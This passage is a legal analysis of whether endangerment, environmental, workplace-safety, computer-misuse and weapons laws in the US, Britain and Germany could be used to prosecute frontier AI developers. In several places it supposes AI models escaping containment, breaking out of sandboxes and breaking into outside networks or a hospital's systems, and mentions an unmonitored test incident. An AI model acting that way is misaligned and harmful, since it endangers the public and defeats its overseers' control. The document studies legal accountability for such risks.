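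A developer accused of gross deviation will point out that competitors run much the same risks. Common practice is useful evidence of what a law-abiding person would do, but an entire industry can be careless. The Colorado judges also warned against describing conduct too generally. Driving a truck with failing brakes would seem ordinary if described only as driving a truck. A prosecutor should therefore focus on particular decisions, such as giving a model with known hacking abilities a route to the internet while leaving the monitoring off, rather than on "building advanced AI." A jury could evaluate a decision like OpenAI's failure to apply its own monitoring software before the Hugging Face incident, although that incident seems to have endangered data and not lives.

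### What developers have said about the risk

Some leaders of frontier AI developers have spoken openly about the danger. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, said on a podcast in February 2025 that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation". At an Axios event that September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

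These statements make it hard for the speakers to claim they had never thought about the risk, but they do not prove that anyone consciously disregarded a substantial risk in a particular project. "Really, really badly" could include misuse by criminals or governments, and both percentages concern AI as a whole, including systems built by other people. An airline executive who predicts a crash somewhere in the next ten years has not admitted that tonight's flight is dangerous. The memo about the one-in-twenty model is far better evidence, because its author was writing about her own model just before she trained it.

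Under *Hall*, people disregard a risk if they are aware of it and choose to act despite it, so a developer that knowingly goes ahead with a risky project disregards the risk even if it has hired a safety team. Hiring the team may still reduce the risk, and it may persuade a jury that going ahead was not a gross deviation from reasonable care. Much would depend on whether the company listened to its safety team.

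A rule that relied on candid estimates could also discourage executives from making them. Under *Hall*, a jury may infer awareness from a defendant's training and experience, or from what a reasonable person with the defendant's knowledge would have understood, so an expert in AI safety could not easily escape conviction by keeping quiet. But the jury must still be sure that the defendant actually saw the risk.

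The jury convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, which does not require awareness of the risk, according to the Colorado Court of Appeals' *People v. Hall* (2002). He received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reported. Section 211.2 does not cover negligence, so a jury would have to acquit a developer who should have noticed the danger but did not.

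### Imminence

Training a model may come months before anyone could be hurt, and other people may first have to decide to release it, connect it to equipment or ignore its warnings. In Texas, where the danger must be imminent, this would probably defeat a charge based on training alone. Some New York decisions, including *People v Graham*, also describe the conduct needed for the felony as "imminently dangerous", although the state's highest court has since redefined depraved indifference.

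Requiring that harm be imminent serves a purpose, because until then a regulator can still step in or the developer can change her mind. The further away the harm is, the more a prosecution also depends on guesses about what other people would have done.

There is a decent reply for some cases, because neither section 211.2 nor New York's misdemeanor contains the word "imminent", and people can create a danger well before it hurts anybody. The Colorado judges cited a Connecticut case in which someone had created a substantial risk of fire by wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. A badly wired heater may work for weeks, but it is dangerous because it can start a fire without another bad decision by anyone else.

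On that reasoning, a developer would be most likely to be convicted if she gave a model the means to escape without further human help, for example by running it on a system with an open internet connection. She could do this during training or testing as well as at release. If the model was still on an isolated machine and needed three more approvals before release, a court would have good reason to find that she had not yet endangered anyone.

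### Disagreement among experts

Jurors don't need expert testimony to know that firing a rifle into a crowd is dangerous. But experts on AI disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is negligible or better than even, and there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate it. The prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. If distinguished witnesses honestly put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and one in ten million, a juror might reasonably doubt that the risk was substantial.

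A prosecutor could answer that the crime is taking the risk, so the state doesn't need to prove that the catastrophe would have happened. Juries also regularly choose between expert witnesses. And acting without knowing whether something is dangerous is often part of what makes a person reckless. Under another part of the Texas statute, for example, someone who knowingly fires at a building commits a felony if they are reckless about whether anyone is inside.

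The comparison is limited because everyone agrees about what bullets do to people. People disagree about whether AI development risks human extinction, and I expect that disagreement would defeat a prosecution for creating such a risk in most courts, whatever the defendant privately believed.

A smaller and better understood danger would be easier to prove. Suppose a company's own tests show its agents repeatedly breaking into outside networks, and the company then runs them where they can reach a hospital's systems. Experts who disagree about superintelligence might still agree that shutting down an intensive care unit can kill patients. So the general offense of reckless endangerment may work best for harms much smaller than the ones that make people want to use it. A legislature concerned about extinction could avoid the dispute over how likely it is by prohibiting a defined activity,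 as with drunk driving, instead of asking each jury to estimate the danger.

### The chewing gum factory

A disaster can be hard to prosecute even when the danger was well documented. In the 1970s, Warner-Lambert made Freshen-Up chewing gum at a plant in New York City, using magnesium stearate powder to stop the gum from sticking to the machines. The powder is normally safe but can explode when enough of it hangs in the air. In February 1976 the company's insurer warned that the plant's air held enough dust to explode, and recommended an exhaust system and changes to the electrical equipment. Managers decided to phase out the powder by modifying the machines. By November they had modified one, and the plant was still using about 500 pounds of powder a day.

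At about 2:30 a.m. on November 21, workers were sweeping up dust and blowing it off with air hoses when a small explosion near one machine set off a much larger one. The explosions injured more than 50 people, six of whom died. Prosecutors charged the company and four of its officers and employees with manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide.

In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the indictment. The court accepted that the evidence was enough to show the defendants knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk" of explosion, and assumed that this risk was substantial and unjustifiable. But the prosecution could only speculate about what had ignited the dust. One theory was a spark from a broken metal part. Another was that the machine's cooling system had produced liquid oxygen, which nobody at the company had foreseen. Prosecutors argued that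 the source of ignition didn't matter, even if it had been a match lit by an intruder. The court replied that this would make the defendants guarantors against any explosion until they removed the dust.

Its approach is open to criticism, because the insurer had warned of an explosion and an explosion happened. Under the Code's causation rule, in section 2.03, it may be enough that the harm was of the same kind as the risk and not too remote or accidental. But New York courts have continued to ask what set off the explosion. In *People v Roth*, which concerned an explosion involving a high-pressure washer, a dissenting judge complained that the majority had called the cause speculative even though a fire investigator was 99.9% certain of it.

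If an AI system killed people in a way no one had predicted, its developer could cite *Warner-Lambert* in her defense against a homicide charge. She might have known that her model could escape and do harm, but not how. An endangerment charge avoids part of this problem because prosecutors do not have to explain what caused a death. If inspectors had visited the gum factory on November 20, the day before six people died, the insurer's letter and the dust in the air might have supported an endangerment charge. That case might have been stronger than the homicide case after the deaths.

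The prosecutors would still have had to prove a gross deviation, a question the court did not reach. In their defense, the managers could have pointed to the machine they had already modified. The judges also left open whether the homicide statutes covered manufacturing at all, and suggested that legislators were better placed to weigh worker protection against the effect on the state's economy. A court asked for the first time to apply a general endangerment statute to AI research might also think legislators are better placed to decide.

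### Whether AI development is already a crime

In 2026, people on online forums about AI safety debated whether prosecutors needed a new law. One side argued that AI companies were doing shoddy work on a safety-critical system, like a builder who uses substandard materials in a bridge. Another comparison was to the owner of a dangerous animal who fails to confine it properly. Skeptics replied that American courts dislike speculating about new ways people could die and prefer to punish conduct that resembles something that has already killed people. Most participants acknowledged that they were not lawyers.

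The skeptics are right about the practical difficulty, but section 211.2 does not require that someone has already died in the same way. Earlier deaths matter because they help prove that a danger is real and that the defendant knew about it. Supporters of prosecution suggested using deaths to which chatbots allegedly contributed as evidence, and mentioned a Florida criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting that the gunman allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. Those cases may show that AI products can contribute to a death, but they are poor evidence that a new model will escape and kill people, which is a different kind of danger.

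The bridge comparison is more promising because engineers can test steel and compare a design with accepted standards. AI has fewer such standards, but a company's written safety rules could serve a similar purpose. If a company promised to monitor any model it ran above a certain level of hacking ability, and then ran one without monitoring, a prosecutor would have evidence that the company recognized the danger and skipped the precaution.

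Another forum thread asked whether a company that secretly built a system capable of causing extinction would violate any federal law. Someone suggested the anti-terrorism statutes, which refer to acts dangerous to human life. But those statutes also generally require an apparent intent to intimidate people or coerce a government, which is different from wanting to build a very powerful product. For now, a prosecutor could more easily charge the author of the one-in-twenty memo with endangerment in New York than in San Francisco.

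## Endangerment crimes written for hazardous industries

In a reckless endangerment case, the jury has to decide how much risk is too much. For some dangerous industries, regulators have answered part of that question with detailed safety rules, and legislators have made it a serious crime to break such a rule while knowingly putting people in danger. Britain's Parliament went further and made it a crime for an employer to expose people to a risk unless the employer can show that it took every reasonable precaution.

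### Knowing endangerment

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) is the main US law on hazardous waste. To prove its endangerment offense, in the U.S. Code's *§ 6928. Federal enforcement*, the prosecution must first show that the defendant knowingly handled waste in breach of one of seven listed provisions. These cover, for example, storing waste without a permit and concealing records. The prosecution must then show that the defendant knew at the time that he or she was "thereby" placing another person in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury.

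Storing hazardous waste without a permit already carries up to five years in prison, even if nobody is hurt. Proof that the storage put someone in danger raises the maximum to 15 years, with fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $1 million for an organization, and this also requires no injury.

Under this law, defendants know of a danger if they believe their conduct is "substantially certain" to cause it. They need not be sure that anyone will die. Individuals are responsible only for what they personally knew, so a prosecutor cannot convict an executive by combining what several colleagues knew. But a jury may treat steps the executive took to avoid learning of the danger as evidence that the executive knew of it.

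Prosecutors originally also had to show an inexcusable disregard for human life or extreme indifference to it. *A stitch in time* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, reports that there were no indictments until Congress removed this requirement in 1984. A defendant who worried about the danger can be guilty of the current offense, but not of New York's felony offense.

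The Clean Water Act has a similar two-step offense for illegal discharges. The Clean Air Act's version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 7413*, covers anyone who knowingly releases a listed pollutant into the open air and knows that this puts someone in imminent danger. It does not require a separate violation, but it exempts releases that comply with an emissions standard or permit. The Act also has a negligent version, for people who should have noticed the danger.

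| Offense | Must the defendant have broken a separate rule? | Fault regarding the danger | Maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA | Yes | Knowledge | 15 years |
| Clean Water Act | Yes | Knowledge | 15 years |
| Clean Air Act, knowing | No, but complying with a standard or permit is a defense | Knowledge | 15 years |
| Clean Air Act, negligent | No, but complying with a standard or permit is a defense | Negligence | 1 year |

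### Protex, Elias and Hansen

Protex Industries cleaned and repainted used 55-gallon drums, many of which had held toxic chemicals, without properly protecting its workers. A jury convicted the company of knowingly endangering three of them, the first conviction for that crime under RCRA. Government experts testified that solvents had given two of the three a brain disorder that affects personality and can permanently damage memory.

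In *United States of America v. Protex Industries, Inc* (1989), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Protex's convictions and rejected its argument that a danger is imminent only if injury is substantially certain. The trial judge had told the jury that a danger is imminent if conditions "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious bodily injury" unless someone fixes them. The Tenth Circuit held that substantial certainty describes what the defendant must know about the danger, not how likely the injury must be. The danger to Protex's workers came from prolonged exposure, so "imminent" evidently does not require that the injury be about to happen.

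In 1996 Allen Elias, who owned a fertilizer company in Idaho, ordered employees to clean a tank that he knew contained a ton or more of cyanide-laced sludge. They asked for safety equipment and got none. They had sore throats after the first day, but Elias sent them back in the next morning. Scott Dominguez, who was 20, collapsed in the tank and suffered permanent brain damage. Elias told the fire chief and the doctor treating Dominguez that he knew of no cyanide in the tank.

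A judge sentenced Elias to 17 years for endangerment and three other crimes, the longest sentence ever imposed for an environmental crime, according to the Department of Justice's *Idaho Man Given Longest-Ever Sentence for Environmental Crime* (2000). In *United States of America v. Allen Elias* (2001), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but struck out an order to pay Dominguez $6.3 million, because Congress had not authorized restitution for this offense. According to the Ninth Circuit's companion ruling, *United States v. Elias* (2001), the prosecution proved that Elias knew of the danger by showing that workplace safety inspectors had told him on earlier occasions that his failure to monitor for cyanide and equip his workers created a substantial probability of death or serious harm.

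The defendants in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America versus Christian A. Hansen* (2001) were less obviously callous. They ran a chemical plant in Brunswick, Georgia, whose parent company had gone bankrupt. They had little money for repairs, and wastewater containing mercury and caustic chemicals pooled on the floors where people worked. Several workers described burns, and in the spring of 1993 managers moved 23 employees elsewhere because of the mercury in their bodies. The court upheld the convictions of Christian Hansen, the company's founder; his son Randall; and Alfred Taylor, a former plant manager, for endangerment and other crimes. The founder received nine years in prison, his son just under four and Taylor six and a half.

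Taylor had recommended closing the plant, at least until workers could rebuild part of it. He had also stressed safety training and asked for repairs. But he stayed, and the court cited his memo about "severe" safety problems as evidence that he understood the danger. An AI safety researcher who warns her bosses but still helps run the project could be in a similar position if she has enough authority over the work.

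RCRA provides a defense if the endangered person consented to the danger and it was a reasonably foreseeable hazard of their job. The defense failed in *Hansen*, partly because the company had suspended nine workers who refused to go under one of the buildings. The court also noted that the company's plant in North Carolina did not have these conditions. A prosecutor in an AI case could similarly compare the company with a more careful competitor.

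The law does not require an injury, but workers had been injured in all three cases, so they are weak evidence that prosecutors will act on danger alone. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual*, the starting point for a sentence was the same whether or not anyone had been hurt, although a judge could go above it after a death or serious injury. Senators had intended the offense for the "occasional case" in which only luck prevented a disaster. Federal indictments for environmental crime generally rose from 40 in fiscal 1983 to 134 in fiscal 1990, but the official totals do not count endangerment separately.

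### Rules that an AI company could break

An AI offense modeled on RCRA would need safety rules clear enough for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken one. In *Hansen*, wastewater counted as hazardous if it contained at least 0.2 milligrams of mercury per liter or had a pH of at least 12.5. An AI regulator might similarly set a threshold score on a hacking test and require companies to keep any model that exceeds it offline and to monitor it at all times. Knowingly breaking that rule would be a lesser crime, and doing so while aware of an imminent danger to life would be a serious one. Without such a rule, a prosecutor could not use an omission like OpenAI's failure to monitor its tests as a predicate violation.

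The rules might not need exact numbers. Elias argued that the definition of hazardous waste was too vague because it covered cyanide waste that could give off toxic gas "in a quantity sufficient to present a danger to human health" without saying how much. The Ninth Circuit asked instead whether a reasonable person in the industry, who knew what the tank had held and had heard the workers' complaints, would have recognized the danger. It relied partly on the fact that chemical manufacturers used much the same definition. AI developers agree less about which abilities make a model dangerous, so they could more plausibly argue that a general rule gave them no warning.

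Numerical thresholds can be inadequate or become obsolete. The Environmental Protection Agency's interim threshold for cyanide stayed in its testing manual for 13 years before the agency removed it as unsatisfactory. AI abilities change quickly, unlike the chemistry of cyanide, so a threshold for AI could become outdated sooner. If Congress copied the Clean Air Act and exempted every company that complied with a standard, a developer could avoid prosecution by following an obsolete rule, however dangerous its model was.

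The rule must also be meant to prevent the danger the prosecutor wants to punish. In *United States v. Borowski*, a company had its employees dispose of nickel and nitric acid in violation of the Clean Water Act's limits. A jury convicted the company and its owner of endangering those employees. But the First Circuit held that the offense does not apply when the danger is to employees handling the pollutants, according to a summary by the environmental law publisher ELR, *United States v. Borowski* (1992). The limits regulated what went into the sewers, not how workers handled it beforehand. A developer who files a safety report late has broken a rule, but the lateness does not usually endanger anyone.

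Suppose the developer who wrote the memo about a one-in-twenty chance of killing people had also skipped a containment test that her license required. She would have committed the predicate violation and known about the risk. A jury would still have to decide whether a one-in-twenty chance means deaths "could reasonably be expected". Some jurors would surely say no, even if they thought she was reckless. RCRA's maximum fine for organizations, $1 million, would also be trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

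### Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees (section 2) and to run their businesses so that other people are not exposed to risks to their health or safety (section 3). Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". Failing in either is a crime under section 33, and the prosecution does not have to prove knowledge, recklessness or the breach of a specific rule. The fine is unlimited, and individuals can go to prison for up to two years.

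Under section 40, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The fairness of this reverse burden is disputed. The classic test of what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil case about a mining death. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

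In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the London museum's cooling system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to show that the bacteria had escaped into air that passersby could inhale. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because a possibility of danger to the public was enough.

Fifteen years later, the same court set a limit in *R v Porter* (2008). A three-year-old boy at a private school in Wales jumped from playground steps, hit his head and later died in the hospital of an infection. A jury convicted the headmaster of exposing the boy to a risk. The judges quashed the conviction, holding that a risk must be real and not fanciful or hypothetical. Nothing was wrong with the steps, no child had previously had a similar accident on them, and children use steps everywhere.

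*R v Chargot Ltd* (2008) concerned a worker who died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned and buried him under its load. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the prosecution did not have to identify what the employer had done wrong. It had only to prove that the employer had failed to keep the worker safe from a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person would recognize and guard against. A fatal accident will usually be enough to show that. The employer then has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. If New York had had this law in 1976, prosecutors could have charged the owner of the chewing gum factory without explaining what had ignited the dust.

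In recent years the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, has typically completed between 200 and 300 prosecutions a year and won more than nine in ten. Under the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, judges consider how serious the risked harm was, how likely it was and how many people were exposed to it. Sentences under the Act therefore depend more on the size of a possible disaster than sentences under the American endangerment statutes do.

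Read literally, section 3 might already apply to an AI company in London whose models expose the public to a material risk, though such a prosecution would be new. The company would argue that its model is like the steps in *Porter*, since no AI system has escaped and killed large numbers of people. But a model that had already broken out of a sandbox would be more like the bacteria in the cooling system, which were known to be dangerous and had a way out. Without such evidence, *Porter* would probably protect the company.

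Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict liability offenses, which require no proof of fault, for developers whose AI agents create risks to society as a whole. Krook compares these developers to chemical manufacturers, who can be liable for pollution even if they were not careless. Krook acknowledges that strict liability may be difficult in practice, because people still find ways around AI safeguards after more than twenty years of research. The 1974 Act partly avoids this problem, since a developer who had done everything reasonably practicable would not be guilty.

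But that is hard for a developer to prove, or for a court to judge, if nobody agrees on what good practice is. In older industries, the regulator approves codes of practice. Under section 17 of the Act, a court treats a breach of a relevant code as proof that the employer failed in its duty, unless the employer shows that it met the duty another way. An AI version would need similar codes on matters such as isolating models during tests. They could be easier to update than a statute, and a company with a better method could still use it.

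### Concrete and abstract danger in German law

The German Criminal Code has both concrete-danger and abstract-danger offenses for hazardous industries. Section 328(3) applies to people who breach their regulatory duties while working with radioactive or other hazardous substances and thereby endanger someone's health, or certain property or parts of the environment. This is a concrete-danger offense with a predicate violation, much like RCRA's. For concrete-danger offenses, German courts generally look for a situation so critical that only chance determined whether harm followed.

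Section 327(1), by contrast, makes it a crime to operate a nuclear facility without the required permit. The prosecution does not have to show that the facility was unsafe or that anyone was nearby. The maximum sentence under either provision is five years.

American prosecutors can make a similar choice. Max Spatig kept more than 3,000 containers of hazardous waste in his yard. The judge who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Max Spatig* (2017) remarked that they could have exploded at any moment. But prosecutors charged him with storing waste without a permit, so they did not have to prove that the containers could explode.

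An AI offense modeled on section 328(3) would require proof of a near-disaster, which would be difficult because experts disagree, as they do in reckless endangerment cases. Italy's planned AI safety offense would also require a concrete danger. A ban on large unlicensed training runs would instead follow section 327(1), and a prosecutor could prove a breach from computing records. Some of the people convicted would have endangered nobody, though, and legislators could justify that only if the licensing threshold was a reasonable guide to danger. Model size may become a poor guide if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

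### Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act

In 2015, Parliament added section 3ZA to the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 to deal with the most serious cyberattacks. The prosecution must prove that:

- the defendant did an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, or caused one to be done
- the defendant knew at the time that it was unauthorized
- the act caused serious damage, or created a significant risk of it
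- the defendant intended such damage or was reckless about it.

The damage can be to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Human welfare includes supplies of food, water, energy and money, as well as communications, transport and health services. Someone who breaks into a power company's control system could therefore be guilty even if the power supply is not interrupted. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to national security or serious harm through death, illness or injury.

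This list fits the dangers of AI better than "death or serious bodily injury" does. But a developer who trains a hazardous model on her own computers is authorized to use them. If the model later breaks into a hospital's network, she may have caused an unauthorized act, but she is guilty only if she knew at the time that it was unauthorized. Suspecting that her model might attack somebody is not enough. This helps explain why lawyers found a possible gap in the Act after the Hugging Face incident.

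A legislature could close the gap by replacing the section's unauthorized act with a knowing breach of an AI safety rule and leaving the rest largely as it is. The person who wrote the one-in-twenty memo would then be guilty if she knowingly skipped a required containment test, created a significant risk of serious damage and was reckless about it. Unlike RCRA, this offense would not require her to know that the danger was imminent, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the risk was significant.

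## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons law

Endangerment laws usually let people keep dangerous things as long as they handle them properly. For materials that could kill thousands, legislators have gone further and made it a crime to possess them without a good reason, or at all, even if nobody is at risk at the time. Some American offenses depend on why a person has the material, and others on whether it is on an official list. A few laws ban private possession almost completely.

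### Bans that depend on purpose

Governments cannot simply ban germs, because vaccine makers grow them and hospitals keep samples. The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, instead restricts them by purpose, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A country that joins may not develop, make, store or acquire any biological agent or toxin unless its type and quantity fit a protective or other peaceful purpose. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs, so it also covers ones that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. It has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

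The treaty binds governments, which must pass their own laws to bind individuals. The U.S. Congress did so in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which took effect in 1990, and stated that it did not intend the Act to restrict peaceful research. The main offense, in section 175(a) of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, applies to anyone who knowingly makes, stores, transfers or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organization to do so. Attempting, threatening or conspiring to do any of these things is also a crime, and the maximum sentence is life in prison.

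A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant was planning an attack. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* now defines having an agent "for use as a weapon" to include having it for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes".

In 2001, the year anthrax letters killed five people, Congress added a lesser offense, section 175(b), for knowingly possessing an agent whose type or quantity is not "reasonably justified", in the circumstances, by a peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The offense does not cover agents still in their natural surroundings. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this prohibition as broader than section 175(a), because the jury can compare the material with the defendant's explanation for it. If a man says he is growing a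 pathogen for a small experiment but has far more than the experiment needs, a jury could convict him without any evidence of a plot. Because the lack of justification is part of the definition of the crime, the prosecution would ordinarily have to prove that the justification was missing.

Congress took the same approach to chemicals in 1998, when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the person who has it intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, research or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

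### Lists and registration

A list of dangerous agents can spare prosecutors from arguing about purpose. The Department of Health and Human Services keeps a list of "select agents", which are germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health. The Department of Agriculture keeps another for threats to animals and plants. Anyone who wants to work with a listed agent must generally register. Under section 175b, knowingly possessing one without the required registration carries up to five years in prison, even if the person has a good reason for having it. Giving one to an unregistered person carries the same penalty if the giver knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient was unregistered.

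"Restricted persons" may not possess select agents. They include fugitives, unlawful drug users, members of terrorist organizations, people in the country illegally, and anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. A restricted person who possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. The section exempts authorized government work, and the regulations exempt some agents and laboratories.

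Prosecutions under section 175b depend on an accurate list. In February 2017, William Christopher Gibbs drove to a hospital in Georgia after reportedly getting ricin, a poison, on himself. Police found a substance in his car that tested positive for ricin, and prosecutors charged him with possessing a select agent without registration. But the health department had moved its main list to a different section of its regulations in 2005, and Congress had not updated the reference in the criminal statute. A judge dismissed the indictment in September 2018 because the cited regulations did not mention ricin. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) calls the outdated reference a "scrivener's error", and Congress corrected it in July 2019. Section 175(b) does not depend on a list, but prosecutors would have had to show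 that no peaceful purpose justified Gibbs's possession of the ricin to convict him under it.

### Near-absolute bans

Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, and only two official repositories hold variola, the virus that causes it, for research. Since 2004, section 175c has made it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, possess, transfer or use the virus. The only exception is for work by the Secretary of Health and Human Services or under the Secretary's authority, so a private scientist who acquires the virus without authorization is guilty even if the goal is to develop a vaccine. The minimum sentence is 25 years. It rises to 30 for someone who uses the virus or threatens to use it, and to life if anyone dies. The ban also covers modified viruses above a set level of genetic similarity to the original.

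The same 2004 law applied these penalties to private nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, nobody may knowingly make, acquire or possess an atomic weapon, or "participate in the development of" one, outside the government's own program. The ban applies to US nationals anywhere in the world. Until 2004, the maximum sentence was usually ten years, and only people who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country could receive a life sentence. The superintelligence bill by Sanders and Casar proposes penalties like those for nuclear weapons.

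Purpose still matters under the Act, which defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one. A company may own a nuclear reactor if it has a license. Willfully operating one without a license carries up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's penalty provisions.

| Offense | Prohibited conduct | Main exemption | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
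| Section 175(a) | Making or having a biological agent for use as a weapon | Peaceful purposes | Up to life |
| Section 175(b) | Possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Peaceful purposes | Up to 10 years |
| Section 175b | Possessing a listed agent without registration | Registration | Up to 5 years |
| Section 175b, restricted persons | Possessing a listed agent | Authorized government work | Up to 10 years |
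| Section 175c | Making or having smallpox virus | Work the health secretary authorizes | 25 years to life |
| Atomic weapons ban | Developing, making or having an atomic weapon | The government's own program | 25 years to life |
| Nuclear facility rule | Making, having or using a nuclear facility without a license | A license | Up to 10 years |

### Harris, Butler and Kurtz

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail from American Type Culture Collection, a supplier in Maryland. He pestered the staff about his order until they grew suspicious and alerted the authorities. They found three vials in the glove compartment of his car and blasting caps at his house. Harris said he was researching a book on biological warfare.

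The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that prosecutors were shaken to learn that no federal law restricted possession of the bacteria. The 1990 offense applied only to possession for use as a weapon, and Harris could cite the book to argue that he had a different purpose. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud for claiming that the order was for his employer. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in April 1997 and received 18 months' probation.

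In 1996, Congress reacted to the purchase by ordering health officials to regulate transfers of select agents. It did not require rules on possession until after the anthrax letters, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. In the meantime, in February 1998, prosecutors charged Harris and another man after a witness said Harris had claimed to have enough anthrax in his Las Vegas hotel room to "wipe out the city". The material turned out to be harmless, and the Justice Department (1998) moved to dismiss the charges the following week, though it still accused Harris of violating his probation.

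Thomas Butler, by contrast, was a respected plague researcher at Texas Tech University who had collected samples from patients in Tanzania. On January 13, 2003, he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours, and he eventually told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials. In April a grand jury indicted him on 15 counts, including smuggling and lying to federal agents. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* notes that none of the charges concerned terrorism or the new select-agent regulations, which took effect that February.

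In August the grand jury added 54 counts, mostly for fraud over research contracts. Drug companies had been paying Butler separately for studies whose fees were supposed to go through the university. A jury convicted him on 47 of the 69 counts, but only three of those concerned plague: illegally exporting samples to Tanzania, illegally transporting hazardous materials and making a false statement on the shipping form. It acquitted him of both charges of lying to the FBI and of nine charges about transporting plague. Butler said at sentencing that the bacteria belonged to Tanzania's government and that he had been returning them. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison in March 2004, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed his convictions in *United States v. Butler* (2005).

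The contract charges were not just a pretext, since the university had learned of the payments six months before the vials went missing and had written to Butler about them four days before he reported the loss. But without the plague scare, the FBI probably would not have taken such an interest in a professor's consulting fees.

Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called 911 in May 2004 after finding that his wife had died. The police noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria he was using for artworks about genetically modified food and germ warfare, and called the FBI. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Art or Bioterrorism?* reports that the search warrant cited the peaceful-purpose offense in section 175(b), and that even a spokesman for Kurtz's defense fund thought a full investigation was justified under the circumstances. The bacteria were harmless, and a grand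 jury refused to indict him for bioterrorism, according to Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the "Bioterror" Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008), a post by a legal adviser to his defense.

In June 2004 prosecutors charged Kurtz with two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud over bacteria worth $256, according to CAA News Today's *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008). They argued that Robert Ferrell, a geneticist who had obtained the bacteria for him, had broken his university's contract with the supplier, which had also sold plague bacteria to Harris. Neither the university nor the supplier had complained. Katsnelson's *Geneticist pleads guilty to misdemeanor in "art bioterror" case* reports that Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of "mailing an injurious article". A judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz on April 21, 2008, ruling that the alleged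 conduct would not be a crime even if prosecutors proved it, and the government did not appeal.

These men had little in common, but prosecutors charged all three with fraud and convicted none of them of a biological weapons offense. Weapons charges can succeed when the purpose is obvious. In 2014, Shannon Richardson received 18 years in prison after pleading guilty to making ricin, which she had mailed to President Obama and others. When the purpose is peaceful or just strange, prosecutors who have already started a frightening investigation may look for another charge. After an incident, an AI company could be in Butler's position, with investigators reading everything it had told its customers.

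### *Bond v. United States*

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, discovered that her husband had gotten another woman pregnant. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, car doors and front doorknob. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but reserved her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

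The statute defined a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Her conduct fit the statute's wording because revenge is not a peaceful purpose. Many household products also fit the definition. The federal appeals court that upheld her conviction remarked that the law made "each kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" a potential weapons cache.

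On June 2, 2014, all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn the conviction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion held that Congress had not clearly meant a statute implementing a chemical warfare treaty to reach "purely local crimes", which states normally handle. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought that the statute obviously covered Bond but that the treaty gave Congress no power to punish her. Scalia complained that the majority had rewritten the law and that nobody could now tell exactly what it prohibited.

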